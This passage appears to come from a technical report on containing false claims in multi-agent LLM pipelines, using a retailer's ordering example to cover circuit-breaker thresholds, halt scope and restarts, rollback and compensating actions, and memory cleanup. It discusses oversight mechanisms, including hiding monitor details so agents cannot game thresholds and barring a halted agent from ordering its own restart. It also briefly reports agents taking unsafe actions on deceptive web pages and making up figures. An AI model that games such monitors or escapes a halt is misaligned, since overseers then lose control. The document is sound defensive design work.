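For signals that do involve judgement, the designer has to choose a threshold. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of the first agent's bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If a share *b* of the outputs is bad, the chance that any one output gets a flag is

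f = 0.8b + 0.02(1 − b).

This is 2% when the agent is healthy, 5.9% when 5% of its outputs are bad and 25.4% when 30% are. If outputs are independent, the chance of at least three flags in 20 outputs is

1 − (1 − f)²⁰ − 20f(1 − f)¹⁹ − 190f²(1 − f)¹⁸.

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. The table gives the result for this threshold and its neighbours.

| Flags needed in 20 outputs | Trips when no outputs are bad | Trips when 5% are bad | Trips when 30% are bad | Average outputs until that flag, at 30% bad |
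|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.0% | 33.2% | 97.8% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 11.1% | 91.5% | 12 |
| 4 | 0.06% | 2.7% | 78.7% | 16 |

With a threshold of three flags, the 0.7% chance of a false halt applies to a single, separate window of 20 outputs. The breaker in the pseudocode examines a new window after every output, so a healthy agent would trip it about once every 1,200 outputs. At 200 reports a day, that is a false halt roughly every six days.

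The breaker opens sooner for a serious fault than for a mild one. When 5% of outputs are bad, it opens after an average of about 100 outputs, about five of them bad. When 30% are bad, the third flag arrives after about 12 outputs (3 / 0.254), three or four of them bad. All of these bad outputs go to the forecasting agent unless a gate also holds the flagged outputs. With the gate, only the bad outputs that the detector missed get through, an average of 0.7 before the breaker opens.

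Settings made for ordinary software would do much worse here. SmallRye's documentation for its Java breaker gives a default window of 20 calls and a failure ratio of one half. With 30% bad outputs and the same detector, only 1.6% of windows would contain the ten or more flags needed to trip the breaker. The simplest counter, which returns to zero after every success, would be slower still, taking an average of almost 1,300 outputs to reach five flags in a row. These settings suit an unreachable service, which fails nearly every call, but a faulty agent usually gets most of its outputs right.

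If the detector wrongly flags 5% of good outputs instead of 2%, false trips rise from 0.7% to 7.5% of healthy windows. False flags may also come in clusters. If a heat wave doubles filter sales in every shop, a detector that compares figures with last year's could flag correct figures, and the breaker would then halt a healthy agent in its busiest week.

Retries can cause a false trip too. In SmallRye's breaker, each retry counts as a separate call. If a gate returns one difficult report to the first agent twice, and the detector flags all three attempts, that report alone opens a breaker set to trip at three flags. It seems better to count each report once, however many attempts it takes.

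A counting breaker therefore suits repeated faults but cannot contain a single false claim, because one bad figure produces at most one flag and the breaker trips at three. With a threshold of one, the breaker would stop a healthy agent about once every 50 outputs and still miss one bad figure in five, so containing a single error requires a gate or a firebreak.

### How much to stop

The retailer could halt one tool, one agent, a branch of the pipeline or all of it. A narrower halt interrupts less useful work, but it may let the error keep spreading.

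| Scope | Example from the retailer | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | Stop using the new report scanner | The agent may turn to a less reliable source |
| One agent | Stop the agent that reads reports | Other agents may still use what it wrote earlier |
| One branch | Stop all work on water filters | The same misreading may affect other products |
| Whole pipeline | Stop all orders | Shops may run out of goods |

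Microsoft warns against putting one breaker in front of several independent providers, because a combined error count can block the healthy ones and leave calls going to the faulty one. Suppose one of the ten shops has a scanner that produces only wrong figures, and the other nine have no errors. With the same detector, the combined flag rate is (0.8 + 9 × 0.02) / 10, or 9.8%, and a shared breaker trips in about 31% of windows, stopping all ten shops each time. A separate breaker for the faulty shop would open after about four of that shop's reports and leave the others running.

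With a separate breaker for each of the ten shops, a false trip would stop only a tenth of the work. The total number of false trips would stay the same, since each breaker would still trip falsely about once per 1,200 of its own outputs. But a fault in the model would affect every shop, and ten separate counts would take longer to reveal it than one shared count. The retailer could keep a shared breaker with a higher threshold to catch such faults.

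*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system needs to track every subtask an agent has delegated, so that an interruption reaches those as well. If the forecasting agent has asked three others to research demand, halting it alone leaves them working on the false figure. Anything already in shared memory also stays there until a rollback removes it.

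### Halts that escalate in steps

The scope of a halt need not be fixed in advance. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose breakers that respond in tiers, an idea they borrow from the trading halts of financial markets. They have in mind a future market where large numbers of AI agents buy and sell services inside a controlled environment.

The breakers would monitor for sudden rises in the number of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and new tools appearing in the network at a high rate. At the lowest tier, the system would charge more per transaction or limit how often services can be called, either for particular fast-moving agents or for one section of the market. At the highest tier, it would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically trigger analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume only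 after the anomaly was classified and, if necessary, contained.

The proposal also withholds details of the monitoring from the agents to make it harder for them to game the thresholds. This secrecy matters more in an open market than in the retailer's pipeline, where the agents have no obvious reason to avoid a breaker.

Most of the proposed signals measure speed and volume. They could reveal a runaway exchange between agents, but a false figure that moves at an ordinary pace would leave them unchanged. The tiers themselves transfer well to a smaller pipeline that uses better signals:

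1. At two flags in 20 outputs, a person has to approve every order that depends on the first agent. This would happen in 6% of healthy windows, which is tolerable because the work continues.
2. At three flags, the first agent stops and the rest of the pipeline finishes work that does not depend on it.
3. If breakers on two different agents open within an hour, all new orders stop.

The retailer also has to define "non-essential" in advance, because a halt that covers the whole ordering system might prevent staff from cancelling the order for the 40,800 filters.

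### What happens to waiting work

Reports keep arriving while the breaker is open, and the pipeline can refuse them, store them, send them elsewhere or return a default answer. Microsoft suggests recording refused requests in a journal and replaying them later, and Fowler gives the example of a credit card authorisation that waits in a queue.

A queue can take much longer to clear than the halt that caused it. If the first agent stops for two days while 200 reports arrive each day, 400 accumulate. If it can then read 250 a day, it clears only 50 of the backlog each day and needs eight days to catch up. Fowler notes that a full queue can itself trip a breaker, so a halt in one place may cause another upstream. Some of the stored work will also be out of date. An order based on last week's stock should go back to the start of the pipeline instead of continuing from where it stopped.

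Sending the reports to a backup agent avoids the delay, but a backup that uses the same model may misread the new layout in the same way. It may also be unable to handle the extra volume.

A default answer is the most dangerous option for an agent pipeline. Fowler and Microsoft both suggest showing older stored data when a service is down, which works well for a web page that warns its visitors. In the retailer's pipeline, however, last month's figure of 1,300 filters could enter the forecast as if it were a new reading, and the breaker would have replaced one silent error with another. A program should label the figure as old and keep it out of purchase orders unless a person approves it.

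### Failures that a halt can cause

An agent that expects a sales figure and receives nothing may make one up, or treat the breaker's error message as data, as happened with the "platform crisis" in Wu's records. Velida's tools return a short structured error to the agent, which can tell the user that the data is unavailable. This is clearer than a raw error report, but the outcome still depends on how the agent responds. For an order, it would be safer for a program to end the run when a required figure is missing.

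When a run hits a cap or an open breaker, the surrounding program should end it with a status such as "stopped before completion", in a field that later programs have to read. It should not print a final answer that no agent wrote, as happened in some of the Magentic-One failures.

When one agent halts, retries can cause others to halt too. Microsoft advises that the code that retries a call should detect when a breaker has rejected it, and stop retrying if the fault is not temporary. Otherwise the forecasting agent may keep requesting figures from a stopped agent, and a user who sees no answer may resubmit the request. If the forecasting agent has its own breaker, that breaker should count rejected calls separately from bad outputs. Counting them together could stop a healthy forecasting agent only because the one before it has stopped.

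Halting in the middle of an action is riskier still. If the fifth agent stops after sending an order but before recording it, a restarted agent may send the same order again. To prevent this, a program can give each order a unique number and have the supplier's system reject duplicates, or let the agent finish the action before halting it.

### Who may restart the agent

A timer is a reasonable way to restart after an outage, because services often recover within minutes. By default, SmallRye waits five seconds and then closes the breaker after one successful trial. But an agent that misreads a new report layout will still misread it five seconds later unless someone has changed the prompt, the model or the scanner.

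One successful trial would also be weak evidence of recovery. With the detector from the threshold calculation, an agent that still gets 30% of reports wrong passes a single trial about 75% of the time. Requiring ten passes in a row reduces that to 5%, but a healthy agent would then pass only 82% of the time because of false flags.

Reports with known answers make better trials because a program can check the agent's figures exactly. A healthy agent that reads all ten reports correctly will pass, while one that misreads 30% of reports will pass only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Microsoft similarly allows a breaker to test a service with a special health check instead of real requests. Some of the test reports should use the layout that caused the trouble, and none should lead to a real order.

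Fowler and Microsoft both want staff to be able to open or close a breaker by hand. For the retailer, a program could restart an agent after timeouts, but after a failed check against the shipping record, a named person would have to find the cause first. Neither the halted agent nor any agent waiting for its output should be able to order the restart. The pipeline also needs a safe way to resume after an unjustified halt, which Tomašev and colleagues list as a requirement.

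Restarting too soon can make the breaker switch repeatedly between open and half-open, and Microsoft warns that this slows the applications that depend on the service. Waiting too long blocks a component that already works. If false halts happen every six days, staff may get used to pressing "restart" without looking. If they do, the retailer should raise the threshold or improve the detector.

### OWASP's guidance and how to test a breaker

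OWASP (2025), which publishes guidance on software security, worked with more than 100 experts on a list of the ten most critical security risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the eighth risk, "Cascading Failures", as false signals that pass through automated pipelines with growing impact. It names a real incident or exploit for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

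Velida quotes ten guidelines on the subject from the full OWASP document. Several of them concern halts:

- Set quotas, limits on progress, and circuit breakers between the planner and the executor (the part that decides what to do and the part that does it).
- Throttle or pause the system when commands spread unusually fast.
- Compare agents' decisions with a baseline to notice gradual decline.
- Replay the last week's recorded actions in an isolated copy of the system before loosening any rules.

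In the retailer's pipeline, a breaker between planner and executor would sit before the fifth agent. If it tripped, the other four could continue to read reports and draft orders, but nothing would go to a supplier. This position works well when the main danger is an action that is hard to reverse, although the drafts could still put false figures into shared memory.

The guidance offers sensible measures but no thresholds for the retailer's case, and there is little evidence that breakers work for agents. Fowler, Microsoft and Velida describe engineering practice but report no controlled tests of breakers in language-model pipelines. The tiered halts are a proposal, and Xing and Lin list the design of automatic interrupts for groups of agents as an open research problem. Breakers have prevented overload in ordinary software, but this does not show that they limit the spread of false claims.

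The retailer can fill part of this gap by trying many thresholds on a log of past flags. This requires no new model calls, because a counting breaker depends only on the sequence of flags. By the rule of three used earlier for leaks, about 3,600 outputs from healthy periods without a false trip would suggest a false-trip rate below one in 1,200. To measure the benefit, the retailer would run the pipeline on recorded reports with 5% or 30% of the figures altered, and count the false figures that reach an order with and without the breaker. It should also compare usable completion in these runs.

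## Undoing an error that has already spread

Suppose a clerk compares the order with the sales report, sees that the shop sold 1,400 filters, and halts the first agent. The forecast of 42,000 is still in the planning folder, the draft order is still for 40,800, and an agent has saved a note in long-term memory that filter sales rise tenfold in autumn. Other agents can still use all three. The retailer has to find and replace everything that depends on the wrong figure, preferably without discarding sound work.

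Few published systems can undo an error that has already spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count combines three operations: restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects are rarer still.

### Repairing a six-step run

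If lookups count as separate steps, the retailer's order takes six. Step 1 retrieved the wrong figure, and steps 2 and 3 never used it.

| Step | Task | Steps whose output it used | Result with the error | Result after repair |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve last month's filter sales | None | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 | Count the filters in the warehouse | None | 1,200 | Kept |
| 3 | Fetch the suppliers' price lists | None | Price lists | Kept |
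| 4 | Forecast three months of sales | 1 | 42,000 | 4,200 |
| 5 | Calculate the purchase | 2 and 4 | 40,800 | 3,000 |
| 6 | Choose a supplier and draft the order | 3 and 5 | Bulk supplier | New choice |

The repair goes as follows.

1. During every run, a program records which outputs each step used, as in the third column.
2. When the clerk reports the figure, the program marks step 1, then every step that used its output, and continues until it finds no more. It marks step 4, then step 5, then step 6.
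3. The program stops any marked steps that are still running and hides their outputs from other agents.
4. It restores the files those steps changed to their last versions from before the error.
5. A person reads the original report and replaces 14,000 with 1,400.
6. The pipeline reruns steps 4, 5 and 6 in that order and keeps the results of steps 2 and 3.

If all steps take the same amount of work, this halves the work of a full rerun. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole pipeline's state, would be less selective. If the steps ran in numerical order, the last state without the error is the one before step 1, so restoring it would also discard the stock count and price lists. A recent checkpoint would probably contain the error, since Wang and colleagues found that errors usually enter early.

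The correction has to come before the rerun, because an agent that rereads the bad scan may see 14,000 again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together, but lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts, which here could include a warning that the scan is unreliable.

Someone also has to confirm that the repair worked. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) treats an agent's statement that it has finished a task as a claim for an independent verifier to check. It keeps failed attempts in the history instead of overwriting them, so the retailer could later see why two versions of the order exist.

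### Gaps in the dependency record

The repair can miss steps if the record is incomplete. Suppose that step 5 reads the forecast from a shared folder, but the program records only messages. The record then has no link from step 4 to step 5, so the search ends at step 4. The pipeline corrects the forecast to 4,200 but leaves the order for 40,800 in place. If the program has a 95% chance of recording each link, independently of the others, it records all three links between the sales figure and the order only 86% of the time (0.95³).

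Recording an unnecessary dependency does less harm than missing a real one. If the record wrongly showed that the price lists depended on the sales figure, the pipeline would fetch them again needlessly. *Eureka* (2026) proves that a missing dependency can leave an invalid conclusion in use, and therefore recommends recording too many dependencies rather than too few.

Links also differ in reliability. A program can log what a step read, a model can infer a link from the trace, or an agent can name its own sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats the agent's own account as the least reliable, because a cited source may not support the claim. The survey also warns that a step does not necessarily depend on the one before it. *ASCon* (2026) uses a model to infer links in traces that don't record them. A step counts as dependent on an earlier one if it uses that step's content, works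 within a goal or limit set by that step, or responds to its output.

A log of what each step read is the safest starting point for a repair, but it can make the repair very broad. If every agent reads the whole conversation, every step after the error is suspect, and a selective rerun becomes almost complete. Limiting what agents pass to each other makes errors easier to undo and less likely to spread.

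Selective repair may save little even when the record is good. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) tested it on procedural workflows in which facts changed four times in a row. A program built the dependency graph from what the agents had read, and the model then repaired only the affected decisions. In the final test, with 60 new workflows run twice each, gpt-6.1-sol produced completely correct plans every time, whether it repaired selectively or worked from the full context, and selective repair lowered the estimated total cost by 4.0%. For gpt-6-luna, selective repair reduced the share of correct plans from 99.6% to 84.8%.

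Such graphs omit options the agent never looked at. Step 6 may have opened only the bulk supplier's record because 40,800 filters seemed like a bulk order. To order 3,000, it needs the records it skipped. Retinraj's final version therefore included a directory of the available records and fields. Rerunning everything may be better for a short pipeline that has not yet acted on anything outside itself.

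A more cautious method comes from databases, and *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes it as a precedent for agents. The Delete and Rederive algorithm first withdraws everything that might depend on the changed fact, then restores whatever still has support without it. If the bulk supplier were also the cheapest for small orders, for example, the retailer could restore that choice. The method works best where fixed rules connect facts to conclusions, which is rarely true of an agent's judgement.

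### SAFEFLOW's log and what its tests measured

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique that databases use to recover from crashes. Before each operation, the system writes a log entry with a unique number, the time, the user's original task and the status "incomplete". It changes this to "complete" when the operation succeeds. After a crash, it repeats only the incomplete operations.

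If the power failed during step 5, SAFEFLOW would keep the first four results and repeat the calculation. It would also keep the 14,000, because a step with a silent error still counts as complete.

SAFEFLOW also keeps a dependency graph. When a step fails, for example because of a timeout or invalid data, the system traces the later steps that depend on it and signals the affected agents to stop, retry or make a new plan. It can then roll back that part of the work. A false figure could trigger the same process, but only after a person or a check had identified it.

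Li and colleagues report three sets of tests:

- In 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, applications and operating systems, ten models took unsafe actions 56% to 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW and never with it. With SAFEFLOW, they completed 92% to 99% of the tasks correctly.
- In 25 scenarios where two to five agents competed for shared resources, GPT-4.1 completed one scenario without SAFEFLOW and all 25 with it.
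- On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, agents with SAFEFLOW refused all 440 variants.

None of these results separately measures recovery from a crash or the removal of a false claim that other agents have already adopted. The first set comes closest to measuring how the system handles false content, but the improvement probably comes from SAFEFLOW's trust labels and verifying model, which keep an agent from acting on untrusted content in the first place. The tests compared the whole system with no system, so they don't show what the log or the dependency graph contributed.

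### SagaLLM and other transactional designs

Restoring a file does not withdraw an order that a supplier has already received. The saga, a database method from 1987, handles such cases by pairing each step with a *compensating action* that reverses its effect as far as possible. If the third of three steps fails, the system runs the compensating action for the second step and then the one for the first.

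*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents. In its travel example, one agent books a flight, another a hotel in Berlin and a third a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, and replans the affected part of the trip. It keeps the confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the agents' conversations, so it can cancel a booking even if the agent that made it has lost track of it.

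The tests used two other tasks, planning a family dinner and planning a wedding, each with and without a disruption. In the wedding task, an accident at 1:00 tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 then wrote a plan that had a driver set off for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there by 12:40. SagaLLM addresses such mistakes by keeping a permanent log of completed actions that a new plan cannot rewrite.

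Chang and Geng describe individual cases and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible. The delayed flight and the accident were true events, so the tests concerned replanning after a real change. The tests did not cover crashes or false claims, or measure whether compensating actions succeed.

Later designs extend the idea but also need a signal that something is wrong. STRATUS, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, has an agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and can reverse them. A severity score determines whether the system keeps or reverses each batch of changes. The order for 40,800 filters might not affect such a score. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a broader condition, making a task's effects final only if the result meets the task's requirements and preserves rules about its meaning.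 The retailer's limit based on last year's sales could be one of those rules.

### Messages, payments and orders

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action that has already taken effect outside the system. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that crashes just after a bank transfer. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, the agent sends the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a separate payment. A duplicate check therefore works only if a program, rather than the agent, generates the reference number and stores it where a restore can't erase it. None of the 12 agent frameworks examined in the paper guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

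The safest approach is to delay the action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that holding actions that affect outside systems until a check approves them reduced irreversible mistakes. The retailer's fifth agent could write its order to a queue, and a separate program could send it after all the checks finish. The stock count or price may change while the order waits, so the program should repeat quick checks just before sending it.

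| Action | Check to wait for | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a purchase order | Comparison with the shipping record | Cancel before the supplier's deadline | A cancellation fee |
| Paying an invoice | Match between invoice and order | Request a refund | No access to the money until it arrives |
| Emailing a customer | Review of the figures | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message |
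| Deleting a file | Approval by its owner | Restore a backup | Loss of changes made since the backup |

Whether to hold an action depends on what a mistake costs. If 2% of orders contain a serious error, the check catches 90% of them, and cancelling a bad order costs $500, then holding orders saves an average of

0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9 per order.

Holding is worthwhile if the check and the delay together cost less than that. If the retailer could never recover a payment, the $500 figure would be the whole amount.

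Someone should write and test the compensating actions before the pipeline runs. Wang and colleagues note that Planarian, a system that replays recorded compensating actions during rollback, depends on those actions existing and succeeding. For example, if the supplier has already shipped the filters, the retailer needs a different action, such as a return, and a person to arrange it.

### Cleaning long-term memory

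Memory can reintroduce an error weeks after the retailer has repaired the order. Suppose it contains these four entries:

- A: "Filter sales last month were 14,000", from the sales report.
- B: "Filter sales rise tenfold in autumn", derived from A.
- C: "Use the bulk supplier for filters", derived from B and D.
- D: "The bulk supplier gives discounts on large orders", from a price list.

A text search for 14,000 finds only A. If each entry has a tag listing what it came from, a program can follow the tags to B and C and leave D alone. *MAP-Graph* (2026) uses such tags in a memory that several agents share. Each new entry inherits the identifiers of the memories and sources the agent had in view. When an agent later retrieves an entry, the system traces the entry's ancestry and lowers the entry's trust score if it finds a bad source.

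*PACMI* (2026) marks a contradicted memory as stale and keeps memories derived from it out of future searches, for example when an agent recommends a hotel and then learns that it is sold out. For the retailer, the same approach would hide C even if the bulk supplier were still a good choice, so an agent should reconsider C using the corrected figure.

Tags help to clean up an error but not to discover it. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a booking confirmation remains genuine and traceable after someone cancels the booking. Likewise, entry A's tag is correct, because the figure did come from the agent's reading of the sales report.

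Summaries are harder to clean because an agent can lose the source information when it combines entries. Giving a summary the source tags of every entry it draws on prevents this, but then one false entry makes the whole summary suspect. If a summary draws on 200 entries and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, there is an 87% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). It is better to tag each claim in the summary with its own sources.

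Some traces of the error may survive. *MemShift* (2026) found that a record of what an agent read only approximates what its memories depend on. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier research in which incomplete deletion left content behind. A full rollback also has to remove abandoned messages from the session history and undo unfinished writes to memory. The retailer can test the rollback by asking for another autumn forecast. An answer near 42,000 would suggest that something still relies on the false figure.

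Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose recording why an agent accepted a claim as well as where the claim came from. Their design, EB-MAS, keeps a graph of "beliefs", meaning claims that an agent has accepted on some evidence and that guide its later actions. A reviewer could see each change, the evidence for it and how reliable the source was. A component called the Cognitive Firewall would limit or reject updates that have weak evidence but strong manipulative cues, such as false urgency. It would also have to consider whether agents that agree have independent evidence.

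This would help the retailer see that entry B rests on a single reading of one report. But the 14,000 figure came from an official document and involved no manipulation, so the firewall might well accept it. The abstract and introduction present EB-MAS as an argument and a design and report no experimental results, so its effect on errors that have already spread is an open question.

### Whether late corrections are harder

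*From Spark to Fire* argues that a group of agents becomes harder to correct over time, an effect it calls "consensus inertia". The reasoning is plausible. An early correction conflicts with one statement, but a later one conflicts with, say, a forecast, a purchase plan and a supplier choice that all agree.

To support this, the team intervened at different steps and counted the "accumulated polluted rounds":

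| Step of the intervention | Agent that received it | Accumulated polluted rounds |
|---:|---|---:|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The paper defines this measure as the amount of erroneous context the agents produced before the intervention. A later intervention leaves more time for errors to accumulate, so the number would rise even if every correction worked immediately and completely. It measures exposure and does not show whether a correction failed.

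The figures don't show accelerating contamination either. Polluted rounds increased by 0.95 per step between steps 2 and 4, but by only 0.5 between steps 4 and 6. The first two rows also differ in which agent received the intervention, not just in timing.

The result still matters for repair, since more erroneous material takes more work to find and replace. Measuring resistance to correction would take a different experiment. The tester would plant the same error in every run, give the same correction to the same agent at step 2, 4 or 6, and let the pipeline continue for an equal number of steps. The tester would then measure the share of runs in which any agent still relied on the error at the end. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 60 runs each for early and late corrections would usually be enough to tell a share of 10% from one of 30%.
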